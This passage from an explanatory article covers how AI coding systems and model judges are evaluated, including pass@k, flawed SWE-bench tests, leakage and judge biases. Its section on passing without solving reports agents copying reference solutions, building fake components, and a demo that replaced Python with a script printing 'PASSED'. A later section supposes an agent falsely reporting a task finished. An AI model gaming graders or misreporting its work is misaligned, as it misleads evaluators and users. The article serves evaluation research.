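and the evaluator averages this over all the problems. If 3 of 10 programs pass and $k$ is 5, there are 252 possible selections, of which 21 contain only failures. So pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917.

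A tempting shortcut is to take the pass rate of 3 in 10 and treat the five attempts as independent, which gives $1 - 0.7^5$, or 0.832. This shortcut gives results that are too low on average, because the pass rate is itself only an estimate. Suppose a model passes half the time, so that its true pass@2 is 75%, and an evaluator generates just two programs:

| Programs that pass | How often this happens | Formula | Shortcut |
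|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 2 | 50% | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 of 2 | 25% | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 75% | 62.5% |

More attempts shrink the error, but Chen and colleagues found that it does not quite disappear even when $n$ is more than five times $k$. They used 200 attempts per problem.

A large $k$ gives a lot of credit for rare successes. In one HumanEval problem, the model has to write a function that reverses a simple scrambling of text, and Codex got it right in about one attempt in 200. At $k = 100$, its expected score on that problem is still $1 - 0.995^{100}$, or 39%, although a user who asked once would almost certainly get a program that fails. (The opposite measure, pass^k, is the chance that all $k$ attempts pass.)

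The best temperature also depends on $k$. For a smaller version of Codex, a temperature of 0.2 gave the best pass@1 and 0.8 gave the best pass@100. A higher temperature produces more varied attempts, which are more likely to include at least one success. Tuning a system for pass@100 may therefore make its single answers worse.

### Finding the program that passes

A high pass@k is useful only if the user has a way to pick out a passing program. Chen and colleagues tested this with Codex-S, a version of Codex that they trained further on correctly written functions. It solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems in one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, an oracle that already knew the test results could find a passing program for 77.5% of the problems. Choosing the program with the highest average log-probability per token, which needs no tests, solved only 44.5%. A user without tests would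 therefore have missed most of the gain from 100 attempts.

Choosing a program by its total probability instead of its average could be slightly worse than choosing at random, probably because the total falls with length, as it does for any generated text.

Even a few tests can help a lot in choosing among generated programs. Chen and colleagues also tried Codex on APPS, a collection of contest-style programming problems that each include three worked examples. On the introductory problems, a single attempt passed all the hidden tests 4.1% of the time. The researchers then generated 1,000 programs per problem and kept those that gave the right answers on the three examples. A program from this group passed the hidden tests for 22.8% of the problems, close to the 25.0% that a perfect choice among all 1,000 would have solved.

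Without tests, another language model could choose between programs, but it may accept failing code too readily when the code comes from a strong system. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) compared three models' judgements with test results for 35 coding agents. Adjusted for task difficulty, the rate at which the judges accepted failing code was 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half.

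### Tests that accept wrong programs

Many wrong programs pass HumanEval's own tests. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a function that should return the elements two lists have in common, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted the elements but then converted them to a set, a Python structure that does not preserve order. The program passed all of HumanEval's tests for this problem because the elements happened to come out in the right order, but it failed when the researchers gave it [6, 8, 1] as both lists.

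To find such errors systematically, they built EvalPlus, which generates additional tests. ChatGPT takes the reference solution and some existing inputs, and generates about 30 new inputs that might expose errors. A second program then makes small changes to these, such as adding 1 to a number, repeating part of a text or removing an item from a list. The researchers also wrote conditions for 83 of the problems, such as "n must be positive", so that EvalPlus could discard inputs that the function wasn't meant to handle. EvalPlus then runs both the reference solution and the model's program on every remaining input and compares their outputs.

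This raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764. (The first figure is higher than OpenAI's 7.7 partly because Liu and colleagues counted the random checks in four problems as separate tests.) Nearly all scores for the 26 models fell. GPT-4 dropped from 88.4% to 76.2%, and ChatGPT from 73.2% to 63.4%. Some rankings changed too. Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, scored 71.3% on the original tests, behind ChatGPT, but 67.1% on the new ones, ahead of it.

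EvalPlus relies on correct reference solutions, and the researchers found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164. One faulty solution was supposed to check whether a date was valid. A missing pair of brackets made it apply the 30-day limit to every month, so it rejected 31 December 1999. None of the original tests had revealed the mistake.

The number of tests matters less than which errors they can catch. Liu and colleagues also selected a small set of tests that covered the different parts of each program and caught known mistakes, including those made by other models. With about 16 tests per problem, GPT-4 scored 78.0%, close to its score with 764.

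### Tests from real software projects

HumanEval's problems each need only one short function, while professional programmers mostly change large existing programs. SWE-bench, released in 2023, is closer to that work. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. An AI agent receives a project's code and an issue, which reports a fault or requests a change, and writes a patch (a set of edits to the code). The patch must pass tests that fail on the old code, as well as regression tests, which check that everything else still works. The agent doesn't see any of these tests.

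Some of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair or impossible. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, and in August 2024 it published 500 of the better ones as SWE-bench Verified. According to *SLR-Eval* (2026), the best score on it rose from 4.4% to 79.2% by December 2025 and to 97% by September 2026.

The tests still had a basic weakness. A programmer who fixes a fault usually writes tests to confirm that particular fix, so the tests may accept some bad fixes and reject some good ones.

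*UTBoost* (2025) added tests and corrected the program that reads the test results. It found 169 patches in SWE-bench Verified that had wrongly passed. In *SWE-ABS* (2026), Yu, Cao and colleagues had a language model write tests for parts of the code that the existing ones missed. The model then wrote patches that contained subtle errors but still passed, and added tests to catch those errors. The new tests rejected about 20% of the patches that had previously passed (2,184 of 11,041). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

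It is not always clear that the rejected patches were wrong. In Yu and colleagues' main example, the task is to resolve an issue by changing how Django, a framework for building websites, passes a password to a database program. The original fix also converts the password to text first, in case it is a number. The new test uses a numeric password, and 25 patches fail it. That could be a real fault, but the researchers' summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords. Yu and colleagues knew that new tests could be too strict, and they had a language model look for tests tied to details of the original fix and loosen them.

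### Tests that reject right programs

OpenAI looked for errors in the other direction. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audited the 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of at least 59.4% of the audited tasks.

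In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one set of tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue didn't mention, so a patch that solved the problem without a function of that name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features beyond those described in the issue. One issue reported a missing solution to a type of equation, but its tests also covered two other faults that the same programmer had fixed at the time.

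The 59.4% applies only to difficult tasks, where one would expect more flaws. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark if none of the other 362 is flawed. Even that is more than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research group, estimated earlier.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) extended the search to all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They asked two language models to imagine competent developers who had read the task but not the tests or the original fix, and to judge whether every correct patch those developers might write would pass. They flagged a task only if both models answered no. On tasks that earlier audits had labelled, this method caught 89% of those with tests that were too narrow and wrongly flagged 4% of the good ones. It flagged 23% of the full set.

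In one flagged task, a date-entry form crashes if the year is too large. The only request in the issue is that the form should not crash, but the test requires it to return exactly "0-0-0". A solution that returned the user's original input would fail.

Aggarwal and Hu then had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests for the flagged tasks and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. Of these, 61% now passed, and counting them as correct would raise an agent's score by up to 12 points. Some of the 61% may be wrong patches that passed only because the tests were looser. When the researchers had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed those tests also passed.

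When a patch fails a test, either the patch or the test may be at fault. If a test seemed too narrow, the audit in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) required a coding agent to write a patch that followed the task description but differed from the original fix in the disputed detail. The researchers counted the test as faulty only if it rejected such a patch. A reviewer can examine that patch, but someone still has to decide whether it does what the description asks.

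### High scores on flawed tests

A score of 97% is surprising if so many tests reject good patches. Newer models may be better at predicting what the original programmers did. They may also have been trained on the answers, since the issues, fixes and tests are all public and developers train models on public code.

OpenAI tested for such leakage by using GPT-5 to probe three models about each task. For some tasks, all three reproduced details that should not have been available to them. GPT-5.2 wrote out the exact fix for one task from a short excerpt of its description. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced another fix, including the line numbers, from the task's ID alone. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

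Leakage raises scores especially when tests are too narrow, because a model that has memorised the original fix can reproduce details missing from the task description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required an option called `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the option from a later version of the software. A higher score could therefore reflect better recall rather than better programming. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

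### SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks in several programming languages, and many need changes to more than one file. It also gives the agent a list of requirements, to make the hidden tests fairer.

The day after OpenAI's recommendation, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with help from Claude. The most common fault was tests that barely checked the requested change. For example, one task was to let users register without an email address, but both of its tests supplied one. Another task's test required an operator called "is not one of" to return false for the number 3 and the list [5, 3.14159, 4], even though 3 is not in the list. The test was wrong because it was copied from a version of the software with a bug that the programmers later fixed.

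OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher then found 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Engineers who reviewed the same tasks put the figure at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and stopped recommending it. It did not examine the other 445 tasks as closely, so it may have missed some faults. Aggarwal and Hu later flagged 35% of all the tasks for narrow tests alone.

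Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, tried to repair SWE-bench Pro. Scale AI, which maintains the benchmark, collaborated with Reflection AI on the project. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the suspected faults. When they corrected a task's instructions, a second engineer who had not seen the original solution wrote a program from the new text, and the team kept the correction only if that program passed the hidden tests. The team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89.

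| Main defect | Likely effect on the grade | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions never state | Right programs fail | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | Right programs fail | 10 | 5 |
| Grading software or its setup is faulty | Right programs fail | 228 | 19 |
| Tests miss part of the change | Wrong programs pass | 1 | 33 |
| Instructions give away the solution or test details | The task is too easy | 18 | 4 |
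| Other | Varies | 15 | 6 |

These 480 tasks make up 66% of the benchmark. The team counted a task as repaired if any of its own files changed, so this figure does not measure how many grades were wrong. For 223 of the tasks, the only task files that changed were those that control the grading, and some of these changes just stopped the grader from running unrelated tests.

Other repairs made a clear difference. In one task, agents had to find the names of applications on a Mac. The instructions suggested using the folder name when an application's name was unreadable, so agents reported "Sample.app", but the expected answer was "Sample". No agent had solved the task before, but after an instruction to remove ".app" was added, all five systems that the team tried solved it. On the 642 remaining tasks, the best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, scored 99.4%.

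### Passing without solving the task

Dan and colleagues also found that agents could pass tasks without solving them. In an earlier round with open internet access, one leading model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. When the researchers blocked GitHub, the model still passed only 237 of those tasks. SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the benchmark, also blocked such leaks, and 186 of one model's passes became failures while 15 failures became passes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

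Besides copying, an agent could gain marks by altering the software that judged it, because the original grader ran in the same environment as the agent. To demonstrate this, Dan and colleagues wrote a program that got full marks by leaving the project's code alone and replacing Python itself with a script that printed "PASSED". Some real agents did something less blatant, building a fake software component outside their patch when they could not download the real one. The new version of the benchmark copies only the patch into a fresh environment and runs the tests there.

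Another option is to write new tasks and tests from scratch, as Datacurve did for DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 tasks. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE's graders as hand-written programs that check observable behaviour instead of a specific implementation. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve also audited SWE-bench Pro and found wrong verdicts in about a third of the attempts it reviewed. Datacurve was promoting a rival benchmark, but the figure is broadly in line with the other audits.

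### Would the project accept the patch?

The maintainers who run a software project may not want a patch even if it passes fair tests. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied this in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it.) Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and 47 of the original human patches, without knowing who or what had written each one.

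The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though all of them had actually been merged. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score was 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' adjusted scores were on average 24 points lower than their test scores.

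Some rejected patches did not fix the reported problem or broke other parts of the program, and the tests had missed these failures. Others worked but had poor code quality because, for example, they were too long or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 did noticeably worse on code quality than the Anthropic models in the study.

METR also showed the maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. The maintainers found only one issue where the tests had rejected a patch worth merging. This is hard to reconcile with Aggarwal and Hu's study, in which 61% of failed patches passed the loosened tests. However, METR's sample was small and did not target tasks with suspicious tests. The standards also differed, because a clumsy patch that fixes the fault could pass a fair test and still not be good enough to merge.

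The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may write better code. The agents also got only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR did not claim that the models could not write acceptable patches, but a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified does not mean that a project could merge 60% of an agent's patches as they are.

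### What tests leave unmeasured

Code quality matters because other people will have to read and change the program. A patch that copies the same 20 lines into five places may work, but anyone who later finds a fault in those lines will have to correct it five times, and the tests may not detect a copy they miss.

Security faults can also escape ordinary tests. If a website looks up customers by pasting whatever name is typed into a database command, tests with names like "Smith" will pass, but an attacker who types part of a command instead may get the whole customer list. Functional tests check that a program does what it should, but they can't rule out everything it must never do, because the possible attacks are endless. In 2021 Chen and colleagues warned that code models can suggest insecure programs.

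An agent also tells the user what it has done, and tests of the code don't check whether that account is true. Suppose a user asks an agent to combine sales figures from three files, one of which is missing. The agent writes a program that handles the other two correctly and reports that the job is finished. If the tests use only those two files, the program passes, but the user will rely on incomplete totals. To detect such omissions, an evaluator has to compare the agent's final message with a record of what happened, because the finished code may contain no trace of the missing file.

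### When the check is nearly complete

When the task is to rebuild an existing program, perhaps in another language, the evaluator has a much better standard than a handful of tests, because the original can supply the right output for any input. The evaluator can generate millions of inputs, run both programs on each and compare the outputs. EvalPlus does the same on a small scale with its reference solutions. *SLR-Eval* lists rebuilding whole programs among the newer and harder types of benchmark.

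Even so, nobody can try everything. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has $2^{64}$ possible inputs, and at a billion tests a second it would take about 585 years to run them all. A random sample can still limit how often the new program is wrong. If it were wrong on one input in 1,000, the chance of passing 3,000 random tests would be

$$0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$$

so a program that passes them all is probably wrong less often than that. This holds only for inputs like those in the sample. A fault that appears only on 29 February could easily slip through. The original may also contain errors, which a faithful copy will reproduce.

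The check can be complete when the aim is to recover a program's lost source code, the text that programmers write and a compiler translates into the instructions a computer runs. If the recovered code compiles to the same file as the original, byte for byte, the two programs are identical and need no further testing.

A machine-checked proof can cover every possible input without running the program. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel checks every step and accepts the proof only if each one follows from the rules of logic. The same check applies whether a person or a language model wrote the proof, and whether or not anyone can understand it. Nobody has to anticipate particular mistakes, as they would when writing tests, because the kernel rejects any proof that contains an invalid step.

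Programmers can use the same method for software if they can express the requirements as a mathematical statement. For a sorting program, the statement might be that for every list, the output is in ascending order. A proof of this would cover every list, however long. But a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the statement, since an empty list is never out of order. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times.

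Lean can check that a proof establishes a statement, but a person still has to check that the statement matches what they intended. This is easy for sorting, which can be specified in two short conditions. It is far harder for a request such as "make the date form stop crashing", which leaves open what the form should do instead.

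## Using a language model as the judge

For most requests, nobody can prove the output correct or write a complete set of tests for it, so it has to be read and judged. Evaluators now often give this task to a model judge, a language model that scores another model's output.

The usual procedure starts with a rubric. The evaluator then decides whether the judge will score outputs one at a time or compare them in pairs, and whether it will see a reference. People label a sample of outputs by hand, and the evaluator measures how well the judge agrees with them. If the agreement is good enough, the judge scores the remaining outputs, which may number many thousands.

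### The case for model judges

The main attraction of using a language model as the judge is that it saves money and time. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared GPT-4.1 with non-expert human graders, using experts' grades as the standard. Three administrative assistants graded school essays, and three research assistants graded answers about biology techniques. On the essays, the assistants' average error was 16% of the scale, and GPT-4.1's was 3 percentage points lower. GPT-4.1 also did better on the biology answers, but the difference was small enough to be chance. RAND estimated that the model needed less than a thousandth of the money and time. Six graders are a small sample, but the model would still be much cheaper and faster even if that estimate were well off.

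On some tasks, the best judges also match careful annotators. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* with 2,458 checks, each asking whether an AI agent's output met one written requirement. Two groups of people labelled every check, agreed on 90.4%, and settled the rest by looking again. The researchers scored judges by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met requirements that a judge recognises as met and the share of unmet ones it recognises as unmet. Guessing gives a score of 50%.

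On research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 94.7% and people averaged 94.5%. On the records of coding agents, which were about seven times as long, GPT-5.4 scored 89.4% and people scored 90.5%. The human figures are probably slightly too high, since the final labels were based on the same people's work. Ten of the 18 judges scored below 80% on the coding records, so these results don't apply to every model.

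### Writing the rubric

A rubric can ask for one overall score. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) uses a five-point scale for truthfulness, on which 1 means a clear falsehood, 3 a mixture of right and wrong, and 5 a fully truthful answer that doesn't mislead. Without such descriptions, two judges may give different scores to an answer they consider equally truthful.

Alternatively, the rubric can list separate criteria, which shows the developer what went wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, present software that asks the judge about each criterion in a separate call, so that a good impression on one doesn't affect the next. The judge may also answer that it cannot assess a criterion. For yes-or-no criteria with positive weights, the score is

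$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if the output meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_i$ is the criterion's weight. With weights of 3, 1 and 1, an output that fails only the first criterion scores 40%.

A more detailed rubric can make a model a worse judge. The RAND report compared five methods on four sets of expert-graded outputs, and the simplest, a single call with a single rubric, did best overall. When GPT-4.1 judged whether chatbots had complied with harmful requests, its average error was 10% of the scale with the original rubric, 24% with a version that another model had broken into weighted subcriteria, and 44% with a version that a model had rewritten in more detail.

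Peng and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. When they put four or five requirements into one call, every judge they tried became less accurate on the coding records, often by ten points or more. The results probably differ because the criteria came from different sources. In RAND's test, a model had invented the subcriteria, while the experts had graded with the original rubric. Peng and colleagues used human-written requirements, each of which needed its own search through a long record. Splitting a rubric makes sense when its requirements are separate.

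Requirements also have to be checkable. Peng and colleagues discarded about 6% of those they collected, such as one for the "most up-to-date" information with no date given. Even with clear requirements, judges sometimes accepted partial evidence or added requirements of their own. In one case, a coding assistant was not supposed to mention its hidden instructions. It refused to reveal a secret key but cited one of those instructions as its reason. The judge passed the response because it kept the key secret, although people failed it for revealing the instruction.

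A model's ability to write a plausible rubric is weak evidence that it can apply one. Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026), in *Learning to Judge*, had five older models, including GPT-4o, write criteria for four kinds of text. Many of these matched criteria that people had written. When the models applied the human criteria, their scores had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with people's scores for chatbot replies, but only −0.09 to 0.30 for summaries of biomedical papers. GPT-4o's scores for those summaries were fairly stable when the researchers added examples to the prompt (a correlation of 0.73), even though they agreed poorly with people's scores.

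### One output or two

Scoring outputs one at a time gives an absolute result, such as "81% of replies pass", which a developer needs when deciding whether to release a system. But the scores tend to bunch together. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judges rated responses to 5,000 prompts without a reference. The ratings changed from run to run. They also clustered near the top of the scale because most responses look strong on their own.

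Showing the judge two responses side by side can reveal differences that don't show up when each response is scored separately. But the preferred response may still be bad, and the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of systems. Ten systems make 45 pairs for every prompt. The preferences also may not form a ranking, since Alam, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge*, cite evidence that judges can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

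### Showing the judge a reference

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) argues that, for questions with a single right answer, a judge without a reference has to work out the answer itself. Suppose a judge can solve 70% of a set of four-option questions and accepts only answers that match its own. It will accept 70% of the right answers and, if its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options, 10% of the wrong ones. If it tends to make the same mistakes as the tested model, it will accept many more wrong answers.

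A reference answer helps a judge a great deal when only one answer is acceptable. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge of short factual answers had a balanced accuracy of 64.5% with no evidence, 85.2% with a background text and 91.9% with the reference answer. But for summaries, a judge given a reference summary instead of the article scored 55.2%, no better than the 56.5% of a judge given neither. It marked correct sentences as wrong. A reference summary is one of many acceptable summaries, so the judge needs the article.

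References for factual questions can omit correct answers too. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that judging 624 answers by the reference alone wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly where the list of acceptable answers was incomplete. A match is therefore probably right, but an answer that doesn't match may need a separate check.

Judges don't always follow the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped correct references for wrong ones and found that judges often relied on what they had learned in training instead. The same behaviour would also lead a judge to reject a correct reference about something that had changed since its training.

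### Checking the judge against people

Some of a judge's faults show up before anyone has labelled any answers. For each case in its German law exam, *GPBam* (2026) gives the judges the official solution, the solution to a different case, and an answer that merely repeats the facts. A judge that doesn't rank the official solution well above the other two isn't ready to grade real answers.

People then label a random sample of the outputs, preferably without seeing the judge's verdicts. Suppose they label 1,000:

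| | People say good | People say bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 708 | 102 | 810 |
| Judge rejects | 37 | 153 | 190 |
| Total | 745 | 255 | 1,000 |

The judge agrees with people on 861 outputs, or 86%. Some of that agreement is luck, since a judge that accepted everything would agree on 74.5%. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side's rating is "good". In this example $p_e$ is 65%, so kappa is 0.60.

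Although both figures look respectable, the judge reports a pass rate of 81% when the true rate is 74.5%. Correlations may not reveal this kind of error at all, because subtracting 100 points from every score leaves them unchanged. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), judges scored 977 essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest averaged 189 points below them.

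An average can also hide errors that cancel out. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) found that Grok 4.3's scores averaged only 2 points above the experts' but differed from them by an average of 13 points in either direction. Four of the five judges in that test were lenient, whereas only one judge of the essays was, so an evaluator has to measure which way each judge errs.

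The human labels also contain errors. If annotators overlook isolated mistakes, as they did in the summary collections described earlier, a careful judge will look less accurate than it is.

### Correcting the pass rate

When the judge's error rates are known, some algebra can remove their effect. Let $a$ be the share of good outputs that the judge accepts and $b$ the share of bad outputs that it accepts. If the true pass rate is $p$, the judge will report

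$$q = a\,p + b\,(1 - p)$$

and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q - b}{a - b}$$

The judge in the table accepts 95% of good outputs and 40% of bad ones. A reported pass rate of 81% therefore means a true rate of (0.81 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40), or about 74.5%.

When the judge is stricter than people, the correction raises the pass rate instead. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), people accepted 72% of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions, while the judge accepted 62%. The judge accepted 85% of the answers that people accepted and 3% of those they rejected. If it accepted 70% of another model's answers, the corrected rate would be about 82%, provided the judge's error rates stayed the same.

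The formula assumes that the human labels are right, that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new outputs as on the labelled sample, and that it accepts good outputs more often than bad ones. It also treats $a$ and $b$ as known, although they are estimates. If people had found only 25 bad outputs and the judge had accepted 10, the estimate of $b$ would still be 40%, but the true value could easily be anywhere from 20% to 60%. The corrected pass rate would then lie anywhere from 81% down to 60%. Labelling more bad outputs would narrow that range.

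Alam and colleagues cite a result by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that correcting a judge's bias does little to reduce the number of human labels needed when the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates.

When two systems are compared, the correction changes the size of the gap but not the order if $a$ and $b$ are the same for both. If they differ, the correction can make the comparison less accurate. Suppose system A is right 70% of the time and system B 65%. The judge accepts 95% of good outputs from both, but B writes more persuasively, so the judge accepts 60% of B's bad outputs and 40% of A's. The judge's scores are then 78.5% for A and 82.8% for B. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 70% and 77.7%, which keeps the wrong order and widens the gap.

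A judge's error rates can differ between the systems it scores. Judges in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* accepted failing programs much more often when a stronger agent had written them (see the section on code). Rao and Callison-Burch had two judges score three research systems on the same 65 questions. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 3 Flash raised the score of OpenAI's system by 15 points, Google's by 12 and Grok's by 4, which suggests that at least one judge was more lenient with some systems than with others. The safest remedy is to label a sample from every system and estimate the judge's error rates separately for each.

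### Biases that favour some systems

Several known biases can make a judge's error rates differ between systems.

When a judge compares two answers, it may favour whichever comes first. The evaluator can run every comparison twice with the order swapped. If the judge picks the same answer both times for 80 of 100 pairs, the evaluator counts the other 20 as ties, and their number shows how much order matters. Scoring outputs one at a time avoids this problem, although the order of the options in the rubric can still affect the scores.

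Judges may also reward length. An evaluator can test for this by lengthening a response without adding content and checking whether its score rises. When systems write responses of different lengths, comparing only those of similar length reduces the problem. Telling the judge to watch for padding may not be enough. When Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash classify the length of chatbot replies, it recognised 70% of the overly brief ones but only 14% of the overly long ones.

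A judge may favour text from its own model family. The simplest precaution is to exclude such judgements, as the June 2026 comparison of summaries did. An evaluator can also measure the bias by comparing the judge's scores with human scores. If a judge scores its own family's outputs 0.4 points higher than people do, and other outputs 0.1 points higher, the bias is 0.3 points. Exclusion may not remove the bias entirely, since *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites work linking it to how familiar the text is to the judge, whoever wrote it.

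A good answer key can make these biases much smaller. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) turned exams with official answers into detailed rubrics and found no preference for length or family. Small, cheap judges gave the same scores as expensive ones. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges drifted apart. But most open-ended requests have no official answer, and the choice of judge then matters more. On Rao and Callison-Burch's chatbot replies, three judges gave exactly the expected label 60%, 51% and 19% of the time. (A language model had produced those labels, with a second check on only half of the replies.)

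The wording of the judge's instructions also affects its accuracy. Peng and colleagues told six judges to accept a requirement only if the output met it explicitly and completely. On the coding records, this raised Qwen3.5-27B's balanced accuracy by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Kimi was the strongest of the six, which does not fit their conclusion that weaker judges are more sensitive to wording. Evaluators should therefore test each wording on labelled outputs and then keep it fixed for every system they compare.

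### Stress-testing a judge

Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), also at RAND, automated several of these checks in a free tool, the *Judge Reliability Harness*. It creates altered versions of existing outputs. Some keep the meaning but change the layout, wording or length, so the score should stay the same. Others reverse the correct verdict, so the judge's verdict should change too. The tool also submits unaltered outputs repeatedly.

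The researchers tested four judges on four sets of outputs, and no judge was reliable on all of them. On responses to harmful requests, the judges gave the expected verdict 68% of the time when the responses were unchanged, 72% after paraphrasing, and 50% to 62% after changes to blank lines, spacing or indentation. The researchers concluded that changes in layout usually affect judges' reliability more than changes in wording. On a set of questions about national security, though, paraphrasing reduced reliability more than layout changes did.

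The essay results need similar caution. Judges scoring essays from 1 to 6 gave the expected score only 38% of the time when the essays were unaltered, and 35% to 53% of the time after layout changes, so layout can't explain most of the failures. Most tests also used only ten outputs per judge, so one verdict could move a result by ten percentage points.

Overall accuracy is not enough to assess a judge, because two judges with the same accuracy can make different errors. In a test on the records of AI agents, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged 26 of 32 records correctly. Claude accepted 15 of the 16 good records but also 5 of the 16 bad ones, while Gemini accepted 12 good ones and 2 bad ones. At these rates, if half of a system's outputs were good, Claude would report a pass rate of about 63% and Gemini about 44%.

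### Does a panel of judges help?

*GPBam* takes the median score of three judges from different developers, so one unusually harsh judge can't decide the grade. This works less well when the judges make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median of three judges never beat the best single judge and trailed it by up to 12.8 points. The comparison favours the single judge somewhat, because the researchers chose it using the same data they used for the comparison.

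More encouragingly, Peng and colleagues found that the errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding records. This is still more than chance would produce, since two judges that each erred independently on 10% of cases would share about a tenth of their errors. Asking one judge several times also helped, but most of the gain came within three to five votes, and more votes cannot correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. A panel of judges is worth trying if the evaluator has enough labels to check that the panel beats its best member.

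### Judging research proposals

Model judges do worst on tasks where even experts struggle to agree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Estimated agreement between researchers was 53% before the discussions and 68% afterwards for scores they felt strongly confident about. Keeping only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points raised agreement to 77% and left 92 pairs.

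The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice 60% of the time. The margin of error is about ten points either way, so this is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to 50%. Fable 5's agreement rose to 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. The human figure is also an estimate. A more usual calculation gave 83%, but it covered only 50 of the pairs. The labels show only which proposals researchers preferred, since nobody has carried them out to see which would have succeeded.

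The correction formula helps little when the judge is this weak. Suppose researchers would prefer system A's proposals to system B's in 70% of pairs. A judge that picks the better proposal 60% of the time, whichever system wrote it, would prefer A in only 54%. To recover the 70%, the formula subtracts 0.4 from 0.54 and divides the result by 0.2 (0.6 − 0.4). The division multiplies any sampling error by five, so a 3-point error in the 54% becomes a 15-point error in the corrected figure.

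## Measuring consistency over repeated runs

Tests and judges assess a single output. If a user sends the same request again, the system may write something different, and the new output may fail even though the first one passed. An evaluator who runs each test item only once cannot tell whether the system passes reliably or passed by chance.

### Why the same request gets different outputs

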